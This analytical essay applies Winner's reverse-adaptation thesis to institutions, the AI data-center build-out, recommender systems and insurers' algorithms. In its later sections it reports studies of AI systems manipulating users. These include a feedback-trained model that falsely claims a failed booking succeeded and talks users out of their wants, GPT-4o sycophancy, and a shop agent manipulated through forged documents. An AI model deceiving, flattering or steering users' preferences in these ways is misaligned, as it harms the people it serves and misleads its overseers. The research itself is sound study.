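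Because Sills wrote before the change, his case is stronger than an explanation fitted to the facts afterward. The foundation clearly kept its means and looked for an end that suited them. But the case doesn't support Winner's claim that the objective value of the new purpose makes no difference, since children with birth defects needed help whether or not the foundation needed a new mission.

NASA is Winner's main example. After the Moon landings, he writes on page 245, the agency proposed a shuttle, a new kind of short-takeoff aircraft and voyages to the planets, always on the grounds that the aerospace "team" should not be broken up. In 1969 a presidential task group recommended a space station, a reusable shuttle and eventually a landing on Mars. President Nixon approved only the shuttle, in 1972, and by then NASA had canceled the last three planned Moon landings. The agency got a new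 mission, as Winner would have predicted, but the politicians who approved it also cut NASA's share of federal spending, which fell from over 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in the mid-1970s.

On the same page Winner mentions the SST, the American supersonic airliner, as a similar instance. It is a strange choice, because Congress had ended the project in March 1971, six years before his book appeared. Boeing, the unions and the White House all wanted the aircraft, and Seattle was already suffering from layoffs. By Winner's reasoning about bombers, the nation should therefore have needed the airliner. Opponents objected to the cost, the sonic booms and the possible harm to the upper atmosphere, and a majority in both houses agreed with them. Winner also lists the antiballistic missile project, but Congress voted to close its one operating site within months of its completion in 1975.

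The campaign against smallpox shows that an organization can also finish its work and stop. The World Health Organization intensified the campaign in 1967. Health workers found the last natural case in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. Countries stopped routine vaccination, and the program closed.

These cases suggest some conditions under which mission-seeking fails. Nobody depended on the SST, since Boeing had not finished a prototype and no airline had built its routes around the plane. The smallpox program had borrowed many of its staff from national health services and other parts of the World Health Organization, so they had jobs to return to. Anyone could also check whether the program had reached its goal. The polio foundation, by contrast, had its own chapters, fundraisers and income. These differences fit Winner's argument that interdependence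 explains the patterns, but they also mean that reverse adaptation depends on how people set up an organization, as well as on its size.

It is hard to tell from such examples how often organizations behave like the polio foundation. Organizations that dissolve are soon forgotten, so a sample of well-known ones will include too many that survived by finding a new mission. A researcher could get a fair count by listing organizations founded for one definite purpose and tracking what happened to all of them.

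### The AI build-out

The construction of data centers for artificial intelligence in 2025 and 2026 is a large enough system to test Winner's five patterns on, and he could not have chosen it to suit his theory. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion that year, and by October they had raised their plans to $720 to $740 billion.

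The Turkish article *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* reports that the companies invested $496.7 billion in buildings and equipment in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of the $498 billion in cash they made from operations. In the same months of 2025, they had $144.3 billion left after such investment. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in those months of 2025, and nothing in 2026.

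The simplest explanation is that customers want what the companies are building. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that Google's revenue from cloud computing, the business of renting out computers, rose by 102.6 percent in a year to $30.7 billion, and that revenue from Microsoft's Azure rose by 48 percent. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 percent. A company that sees figures like these will build more data centers, and the tool-use model describes that behavior well.

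Some of this demand depends on the suppliers, however. In January 2026 Microsoft disclosed that about 45 percent of its contracted future commercial revenue came from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in which Microsoft owns about 27 percent. An order from a bank or a hospital is better evidence of a need than an order from a company that relies on its supplier for capital. The demand may still be real. If the companies raised their prices enough to cover the full cost of the new equipment and the customers stayed, that would be strong evidence for the simple explanation.

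#### Markets and politics

The first of Winner's patterns is control of markets, through ownership or long contracts. Google designs its own AI processors and, according to ynet, reports strong demand for them from other companies. In October 2025 the chipmaker AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, in stages that depend on OpenAI's use of AMD's chips. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with the support of three of its suppliers, the data center chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*.

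Businesses also sign long contracts for anything scarce, even when they aren't trying to escape the market. Four large cloud companies still compete with one another, and AMD made its offer to take business from Nvidia. This pattern does not apply if customers switch suppliers easily and prices fall.

The companies also face a market they do not control. After they published their results in October 2026, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua, and Alphabet's shares lost 13 percent. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had together spent $45.2 billion more in the quarter than they took in. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. If the companies now cut their plans because shareholders object, Winner was wrong, at least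 in this case, to dismiss the market as a control on large systems. Continued borrowing to build would support his view, though optimism would also explain it.

The companies and their investors have also gone into politics. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light national rules over separate state laws. This resembles Winner's second pattern, influence over the bodies that regulate a system. But in February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards. When companies in the same industry fund opposing policies, it is harder to attribute a single political aim to the system. Laws passed and enforced over the industry's objections would be stronger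 evidence against the pattern.

#### Missions and needs

Mission-seeking fits the build-out least well, since AI companies have not run out of things to do. CoreWeave, at the edge of the industry, is a small example. It began in 2017 by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum with graphics chips, and later rented out the same kind of chips for AI. Its founders found a new use for equipment they had, but their customers had their own reasons to rent it, which is how markets are supposed to find uses for idle equipment.

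When a company promotes a need, higher demand doesn't necessarily mean that people's ends have changed. In 2025 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its household office software and raised the price. Australia's competition regulator sued, alleging that Microsoft had not properly told some 2.7 million customers that they could keep a cheaper plan without it. Someone who pays for Copilot because they don't know how to refuse it adds to the measured demand for AI, but their ends may be the same as before. It would be evidence of a changed end if they later had a free choice and felt they couldn't work without Copilot.

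Google has added AI answers to its search engine and says that its Gemini assistant has a billion users. Yet its managers admit, according to Finance.ua, that neither earns as much from advertising as the old list of links. If Google could shape its users' needs at will, it would surely have created more profitable ones. It seems more likely that Google feared losing users to a rival's assistant, which would mean that the demand for AI answers came from outside the company.

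Google's chief executive also reports that its models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year before. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The number measures how heavily the equipment is used, much like a utility's electricity sales, and it rises if a model takes twice as many words to answer the same question. If Google's managers began to choose products by this number over how helpful users found the answers, that would be application capture in Nguyen's sense. Quoting the number to investors is not evidence that they choose products this way.

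#### Electricity and the race with China

The build-out most resembles Winner's power companies in its effect on electricity planning. By late 2025, large users, most of them data centers, had asked to connect more than 200 gigawatts of new demand to the main Texas grid, where demand has never exceeded about 86 gigawatts. Much of this new demand will never exist, because developers often apply in several places for a single project. If utilities built the capacity to meet it anyway, they would have the same reason as Winner's companies to promote electricity use.

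Texas put conditions on developers' requests for power. A 2025 state law requires large new users to pay for the study of their requests and disclose duplicate applications, and it allows the grid operator to cut their power in an emergency. In August 2026 Texas paused data-center approvals, making developers wait even though its government generally welcomes industry. If the pause ends with faster approvals and new power lines, it would only have delayed the pattern Winner describes, whereas lasting limits would be an exception to it.

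The race with China fits Winner's fifth pattern, the discovery of a crisis. His example of a military "gap" resembles the "electron gap" that OpenAI warned the White House about in October 2025. OpenAI wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States 51, and it asked the government to aim to add 100 gigawatts a year. The difference is real, but China builds power stations for its factories and homes as well as its data centers, so the comparison does not show how much electricity American AI needs.

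The race could still be a genuine reason to build. The American government acts as if it believes in the race, since its export rules ban the sale of the most advanced chips to Chinese companies, although these companies can still use such chips remotely, according to LaC News24. The rules cost Nvidia sales, and its chief executive has opposed them, arguing that they help Chinese competitors. The race is thus used to justify both restricting one part of the industry and expanding another. The pattern would look weaker if companies that cite China kept doing so when it cost them money, and stronger if they cited it only to ask for land, power and lighter rules.

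There is good evidence that companies in the build-out try to secure their supplies, customers and political environment. The evidence that anyone's goals have changed is much weaker, and the growth in paying customers explains a large part of the spending without any such change.

In all these cases, the pattern depends on what people do. Teachers altered the answer sheets in Chicago, deans rewrote admissions policies, volunteers kept the polio chapters open, and executives sign the contracts for chips and electricity. If they stopped, the effects would stop too. The law school applicants are the closest to an exception, because a published list changed what many of them wanted without anyone having to persuade them individually. But the magazine's staff compile that list each year from a formula they chose, and every reader gets the same list.

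## Can an AI system change what its users want?

A recommender system is software that makes a separate list of what to show each user of a video, music or news service, and it can update the list after every click. Like the hypothetical travel app, it may change people's tastes as well as serve them if a company trains it to get as many clicks as possible.

### The conditions

Reverse adaptation of a person is a literal mechanism if four conditions hold:

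1. The system has an objective, such as the number of items a user accepts.
2. Its actions affect what the user wants.
3. The changed wants raise its score.
4. Nothing in its design or training removes that gain.

Many things affect what people want without meeting the other conditions. A radio that played songs at random would give some listeners new tastes, but it would not then play more of the songs that had this effect. With training, if an action scores well because it changes the user, the system will take it more often, even if nobody at the company knows why it works. Engineers thus build the kind of feedback loop that Elster accused social scientists of merely assuming.

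Training favors only changes that raise the score, so users' wants will tend to move toward whatever the system can most easily satisfy, as reverse adaptation requires.

### A worked example

Suppose a music app offers a user one item per round, and its score is the number of items she accepts. She accepts niche items 50 percent of the time and popular ones 40 percent of the time. But she comes to like popular music more, and once the app has offered her ten popular items, she accepts popular items 80 percent of the time.

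Over 10 rounds, the app does better by serving the taste the user already has. Niche items bring 5 acceptances on average and popular ones bring 4. Over 100 rounds, niche items bring 50 and popular ones bring 76, with 4 in the first 10 rounds and 72 in the other 90.

Shifting her taste loses the app one acceptance over the first ten rounds and then gains it 0.3 in every later round, so the app needs another three and a third rounds to break even. After 13 rounds, serving her taste is still ahead by 6.5 acceptances to 6.4, but after 14, shifting it is ahead by 7.2 to 7.

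This is why it matters how far into the future the score extends, which is called the planning horizon. With the same user and the same music, a system trained over 10 rounds will leave her taste alone, but one trained over 100 can score higher by changing it. Engineers often use a discount factor instead of a fixed number of rounds, so that each round counts slightly less than the one before. If the rounds continue indefinitely, changing her taste raises the total score whenever this factor is above about 0.87, and it is commonly set to 0.99.

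Whether the change is good for her depends on which of her tastes we judge it by. The table shows the value of each course over 100 rounds, assuming she never changes her mind about niche items.

| Tastes used to judge | Serving her taste | Shifting it |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | 50 | 76 |
| Her first tastes | 50 | 40 |
| Her tastes at the end | 50 | 80 |

The first row shows the app's own score. Judged by the tastes she started with, the shifted course is worth only 40, less than if the app had left her alone. The company would see that she accepts more music than before, but it would not see this figure. If it asked her, she would probably say she was happy with the app.

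### Hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that an obvious remedy, scoring the system only on the next round, can fail. Engineers call a system scored this way myopic, and it would keep offering this user niche items. The paper studied programs that can improve their scores by changing the people they serve instead of predicting them better. In its terms, an incentive to do this is present if doing so would raise the score, but hidden if the program would never learn to act on it. Myopic training hides the incentive without removing it, so a later change to the training can reveal it.

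In one of their tests, a program could give up half a point in the present round to gain a full point in the next. A program trained only on the present round should never make this trade, and programs trained with a simple learning method didn't. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often made the trade, although each still learned only from the present round. Copies that happened to make it tended to have higher scores when they were compared, so the training kept them.

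Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing people an article raised their interest in similar ones, and people who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks, but it also made readers' interests drift further from where they had started. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, this training increased drift only in those that predicted more than 60 percent of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker ones could not exploit the incentive. The researchers built the drift into the simulation, so the results are not evidence about real readers. They show that a training method can increase drift without any change to the objective.

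Something similar could happen when a company runs several versions of a recommender for a few months and keeps the one with the most engagement. Even if each version is myopic, the company is comparing their results over months, so it could end up choosing a version that increases engagement by changing what users want.

The simulated service could also raise its score by losing readers who were hard to predict. If people with unusual tastes leave a real service, the average taste of its users moves toward the popular even if nobody's tastes have changed. Figures for a whole user base therefore can't show preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by the system serving them. To find it, researchers have to follow the same people over time.

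### Measuring the shift in simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, ran a more elaborate version of the music example, with simulated users who were easier to engage when they had certain tastes. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49, against 5.71 for a myopic one. Judged by the users' initial tastes, however, the long-term recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one 1.99. The myopic recommender also pushed users' tastes in the same direction, though less strongly.

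The researchers proposed that companies estimate such shifts before releasing a recommender, using records of how people responded to earlier ones. They then trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from their initial tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random items. Its score, judged by users' initial tastes, rose to 6.21, while engagement fell to 5.28, about 30 percent less than the long-term recommender achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that competes for people's time might well reject it.

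The researchers designed the simulation so that the system would benefit from changing its users, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice.

### Whose tastes should count?

The penalty assumes that the tastes people start with deserve protection, which is open to dispute. The numbers in the music example could also describe a system that shifts a user's taste toward conspiracy videos, which would look like manipulation, or toward language lessons that become enjoyable after the tenth, which would look like good teaching.

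*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) expresses this problem mathematically. Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to a new state and earns a reward according to a fixed rule. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The person rates each action according to θ, and the system's actions can change θ. A recommender that counts clicks adds up r(θ₀, a₀) + r(θ₁, a₁) + r(θ₂, a₂) and so on, where r is the person's rating of each action a at the time. To judge every action by the person's initial preferences, one would replace every θ with θ₀.

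Carroll and colleagues considered simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of tastes and cannot return to the first after leaving it. They proved that if the long-run average reward is higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that counts ratings as they happen will change the person once its planning horizon is long enough. The result applies to the music example, because 0.8 is more than 0.5.

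A longer horizon can also remove an incentive, so no single length is safe for every kind of influence. Clickbait raises engagement immediately but reduces trust in the service. A myopic recommender would therefore show it every time, while one with a longer horizon would learn to avoid it. According to the researchers, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

They compared eight answers to the question of whose preferences the system should serve, and found a fault in each. Judging the system by a person's first preferences can lock those preferences in, so that it keeps encouraging unhealthy habits after the person has begun to doubt them. It can also make the person miserable. In an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate a poet's life. An assistant that served his first ambition would push him into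 that life and keep him there.

Judging the system by the user's final preferences gives it even more reason to change them. In the music example, the user would look back and value ten popular items at 8, compared with 5 for niche ones, so the shift would benefit the system from the tenth round on. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human ratings has a similar weakness, because people rate an answer after it may already have influenced them.

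They also proposed a cautious rule, under which a system may act only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The rule allows teaching that both the beginner and the expert would approve of, but in many situations it allows no action. What it permits also depends on what would happen without the system. In the music example, the rule would forbid the shift if the woman could find niche music just as well by herself, since 40 is less than 50, but would permit it if she would otherwise have no music.

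The formal work shows that literal reverse adaptation is possible and when to expect it. Since 2024, some of the same researchers have studied language models, where the evidence is more direct. Proving that reverse adaptation happens to real users would require showing that a system can persuade people, that training rewards it for doing so, and that what people want has changed in a lasting way.

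### Can a system persuade people?

The best evidence that AI systems can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In the first, people in Britain rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, spent about eight hours preparing and could win £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

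Coaching the debaters narrowed the AI's lead in persuasiveness but did not close it. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person. Without this limit, the AI averaged 294 words per reply and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. This suggests that the AI was more persuasive mainly because it supplied more information.

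Opinions about policy differ from wants, but another of the experiments measured real donations. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

These results show that AI can persuade people, at least in writing and in the short run. Because the researchers chose the position and instructed the AI to argue for it, the results do not show that AI would try to persuade anyone unprompted. In a campaign that used AI this way, people would be using a powerful tool to change other people's minds.

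### Does training reward it?

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when nobody asks a model to persuade. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had trained to behave safely, talk to simulated users who rated its answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then trained it to make well-rated answers more likely, and repeated the process several times.

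Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or steal, and liked being encouraged, the model learned to encourage them. Even when only 2 percent of users responded well to this, the model learned to recognize them from descriptions of their character and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language mostly failed to detect the problem.

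The researchers' booking experiment comes closer to reverse adaptation than encouraging someone who already wants to steal, because such encouragement does not change what the person wants. Users asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, and they gave bad ratings if the model admitted this. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the first model learned to discourage users from wanting the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

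Williams and colleagues used another language model in place of real users to supply the ratings. They trained the model over only one or two exchanges. When they tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behavior did not increase much. Their experiments therefore show that training can reward influence within a conversation, but they do not test the slower influence in the music example, which is rewarded only after many rounds.

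A related problem appeared in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything, a fault researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. It later explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had made several changes at once, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. The company also broke the fourth condition by noticing the effect and removing it. It could do so because the flattery was blatant, and a gradual change in users' tastes would be harder to notice.

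Ratings from many real users suggest the same. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, used a language model to look for conversations with Claude that might distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or make personal decisions for them. Among over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings seem to discourage the harms that people notice but reward some that they don't. The share of thumbs-up was well below average when people showed signs, often expressions of regret, of having acted or judged against their own values, but it stayed above average when they had apparently adopted false beliefs.

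Instead of training on raw ratings, a company can train on scores from a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. Anthropic uses such models. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to take over a user's judgment, and had one of Anthropic's preference models choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. Having more answers to choose from did not much change how often the model picked a harmful one. On this test, the training neither strongly rewarded taking over people's judgment nor reliably discouraged it.

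There is good evidence that user feedback can reward a system for influencing people, but weaker evidence about how much companies' training actually does this. Much of the behavior that scores well is agreeing with people, which doesn't require changing what they want.

### Have people's lasting wants changed?

Sharma and colleagues also examined 1.5 million ordinary conversations from one week in December 2025. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in 0.076 percent of them. Severe risks to people's moral judgment or their control over decisions were rarer. In 0.018 percent, they found signs that people had already done something at odds with their own values. For instance, some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then felt it did not sound like them. Such regret is evidence that their wants had not changed, because they were judging the result by values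 they still held.

A search for regret cannot find people whose values had changed, because they would not complain. The researchers found no confirmed case of distorted moral judgment in these conversations, but they warn that their method could easily miss one. They saw each conversation separately and could not follow anyone from one week to the next. A person who asks Claude every day whether to leave a partner may be changing their idea of a good relationship, or may have made up their mind before the first question.

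Field experiments on social media feeds follow the same people for longer. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 American election. People spent less time on the platforms and saw different material, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. Ranking may have little effect on attitudes, or years of ranked feeds may already have had an effect that three months without them could not undo.

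An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, lends some support to the second explanation. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported assigning nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on some political questions, but people who switched away from it did not shift the other way. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was gone. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing a lasting change in what people choose to read. But continuing to follow an account takes no effort, so some users may not have bothered to stop.

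During the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder people's feeds on X without the company's help. They reported in *Science* (2025) that showing people more or fewer hostile partisan posts for ten days changed their feelings toward the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers chose which posts to move up or down, so their experiment shows that a feed's order can influence people, but not that a platform's objective rewards a system for influencing them.

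Some effects of AI on people's minds last. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, conversations with a language model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. But the researchers had told the model to argue against the theory, and they measured belief, not what people wanted.

Nobody appears to have shown all three things in the same group of people. To test them directly, researchers could randomly assign new users of a service to a myopic recommender or a long-horizon one for several months. Some weeks after the users stopped, the researchers would offer both groups the same free choice elsewhere, such as a ticket to one of several concerts. If the long-horizon group chose more of what had been easiest for its recommender to supply, the shift would have lasted after people stopped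 using the system that caused it. The company would have to disclose what it had trained each system to maximize, which may be why outsiders have not run such a test.

### The objection that all media shape taste

A skeptic can say that recommender systems do nothing new, since record companies once paid disc jockeys to play a song until listeners liked it, and television networks have long dropped programs with low ratings. Carroll and colleagues agree that marketing, political campaigns, therapy and education already influence what people want, and Winner himself accepted that needs have never been wholly autonomous.

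One reply is that AI differs in scale. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that an AI system can produce many possible messages and send the most persuasive, never gets tired, and can adjust its approach based on all its earlier conversations. A salesperson can do a little of this with each customer, but not with millions at once. The persuasion experiments support the point about scale more than the idea that AI has a new kind of power over people, since the AI's advantage over the debaters vanished when it had to write at their speed.

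The objection is strong against the view that a change in taste must be harmful because a machine caused it. As Krueger and colleagues note, people also change their preferences because of good arguments and evidence, and preventing that would be a mistake. But the claim that the mechanism is literal is about how the change comes about, so the objection does not affect it. If every disc jockey stopped promoting a song, the promotion would end. Television ratings are closer to a recommender's score, but an executive reads them and can keep an unpopular program on the air. A recommender that meets the four conditions would go on shifting tastes without anyone deciding that it should.

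Older media also influenced people in public. A radio station's listeners all heard the same overplayed song, and they could complain to one another or change the station. The woman with the music app sees only her own list, and she can't know what the app would have offered her if her taste had stayed the same.

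## What happens to an institution's purposes when an AI system makes its decisions?

An institution's purposes exist partly in documents, such as laws and contracts, and partly in the standards its staff apply when they decide a case. An AI system could change those standards without changing the documents. For example, an insurer might still promise to pay for necessary care while its staff come to treat "necessary" as meaning whatever care its software predicts. In Nguyen's terms, this would be application capture of a whole organization.

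### A prediction that became a target

Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, typically pays for up to 100 days in a nursing home after a hospital stay of at least three days. More than half of those eligible instead choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per person. The insurer keeps more of that money if patients go home sooner. Many insurers hire naviHealth, which manages patients' care after they leave the hospital. UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, bought it in May 2020.

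NaviHealth's program nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with records of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how many days of care the patient will need. The company describes the estimate as a guide for families and nursing homes. But in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) reported that managers had made the estimate a target. According to internal documents, case managers were told to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the predicted days in 2022, and within 1 percent in 2023.

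The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. Suppose the program allots ten patients ten days each, which gives the case manager a limit of 101 days. If one catches pneumonia and stays for 20 days, the other nine have to go home a day early on average.

The documents are good evidence that the 1 percent target existed, and naviHealth's spokesperson did not deny it. The consequences for staff who missed it are less certain. Former employees told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing paperwork late. NaviHealth replied that the target was one of several measures and that nobody applied it to individual patients. It also said that physicians make every decision to refuse coverage, using Medicare's criteria.

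### Findings and allegations

Figures from official investigations seem to support STAT's account. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance company, initially refused 1.4 percent of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled these requests. The federal health department's inspector general examined requests from June 2024 and found that naviHealth refused 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for insurers that handled requests themselves (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). The insurers reversed 97 percent of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed.

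These figures show that naviHealth refused many people who should have been admitted. But they concern admission to nursing facilities, while the 1 percent target concerned length of stay. A 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation described staff using nH Predict to determine the best placement for a patient, which would link the algorithm to admissions. The company told the Senate investigators that the presentation was mistaken if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

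Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1 percent target to limit its employees' discretion, but it draws on STAT's reporting and so is not independent confirmation of that reporting. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue because UnitedHealthcare's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

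In March, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose what its developers designed nH Predict to achieve, how the company evaluated and paid the staff who used the program, and how its AI review board oversaw it. The order does not resolve whether the program decides coverage. UnitedHealth Group denied the main allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to let them represent a wider class of patients, and the case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

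### Did the insurer's purpose change?

Even if everything the former employees say is true, UnitedHealth's purpose may have stayed the same. From the start, naviHealth's founder sold its services to insurers as a way to share the savings from managing care. He had a reasonable case, since some nursing homes had kept patients longer than necessary because Medicare would pay. In 2022, managers from the UnitedHealth division that owned naviHealth reported average savings of more than 20 percent per patient episode. If UnitedHealth wanted to spend less on nursing homes and bought a program that helped it do so, it was following the tool-use model.

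CVS, another large insurer, held even more firmly to its original purpose and turned down technology that did not suit it. The Senate report describes how CVS tested a model built to approve as many hospital and nursing-home admissions as possible. The company found that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that CVS thought it should refuse. CVS also shelved a plan to require fewer approvals in advance, because it would have lost too much in savings.

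The case for reverse adaptation is stronger if we look at Medicare's purpose instead of the insurer's. In 1987 a federal judge ruled that patients in nursing homes have a right to an individual assessment of their need for therapy. In its goals for case managers, however, NaviHealth measured "appropriate utilization" by how closely stays matched the prediction. If a nurse argued that a patient could not safely leave, one of its training documents suggested that case managers say the program had already compared the patient with similar people and ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" This shifts the burden of proof to the patient, who must justify departing from the average.

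The former employees did not accept the new standard, though. They complained in internal messages when the company cut off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics, and Lynch said she felt she had become "just a moneymaker for this company". Like the Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets, they knew the difference between the measure and the purpose. But a case manager who had come to accept the predicted day as the right one would have had little reason to talk to reporters.

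The pattern in this case therefore depended on what people did. nH Predict produced a date, managers made it a target, case managers timed their reviews by it, and physicians issued the refusals. Former employees told Ross and Herman that the algorithm was useful but the company applied it badly. If managers had dropped the target, nH Predict would still have produced dates, but staff would have been freer to ignore them.

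The case would be closer to a literal mechanism if software began issuing refusals itself. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) asked UnitedHealthcare whether it still prohibited software from doing so.

### How predictions could shorten care by themselves

A prediction program could also change an insurer's standards without anyone setting a target. Suppose a third of patients need 10 days of care, a third need 20 and a third need 30, and the program cannot tell them apart. It predicts the average, 20 days, for everyone. If the insurer stops paying on that day and patients leave, the recorded stays will be 10, 20 and 20 days, with an average of 16.7. A program that learns from these records will predict 16.7 days for the next patients, then 14.4, then 13.0. Its predictions will keep falling toward 10 days, the time the fastest group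 needs.

In this example, the insurer comes to base its idea of a normal recovery on its own cutoffs, without anyone deciding that patients should get less care. The real program sorts patients by condition, but the same thing could happen within any group whose members recover at different speeds.

It is unknown whether this has happened at naviHealth. The company says its database includes other Medicare Advantage patients, but it has not explained where the records come from or how often it updates them. The effect would also be weaker if many patients won their appeals or paid to stay longer. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that length of stay is not a biological variable, because people also leave when they run out of money or their insurance is poor. A program trained on past stays also learns from those departures.

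### Shops run by AI agents

People stood between nH Predict and the patient, but a series of small experiments gave an AI agent more control. In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the results in *Project Vend* (2025). The instructions told the agent, nicknamed Claudius, that it owned a vending machine and should make a profit by stocking popular products, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius chose the products, set prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system, while Andon's staff stocked the shelves.

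The business was worth about $1,000 at the start and just under $800 at the end. When a customer offered Claudius $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claudius said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that training Claude as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests.

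In a second phase, described in December 2025, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius better records of its costs and added a second agent as chief executive. Weeks with a loss became rare. The new executive was supposed to impose discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to procedures than to the executive, such as having Claudius check prices and delivery times before replying to customers. People still had to step in. The agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price until an employee told them about a 1958 law that bans trading in onion futures.

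When journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* tested the system in their newsroom in late 2025, they persuaded Claudius to cut its prices to zero, partly with forged documents from an imaginary board of directors. Claudius gave away a PlayStation, and the shop ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

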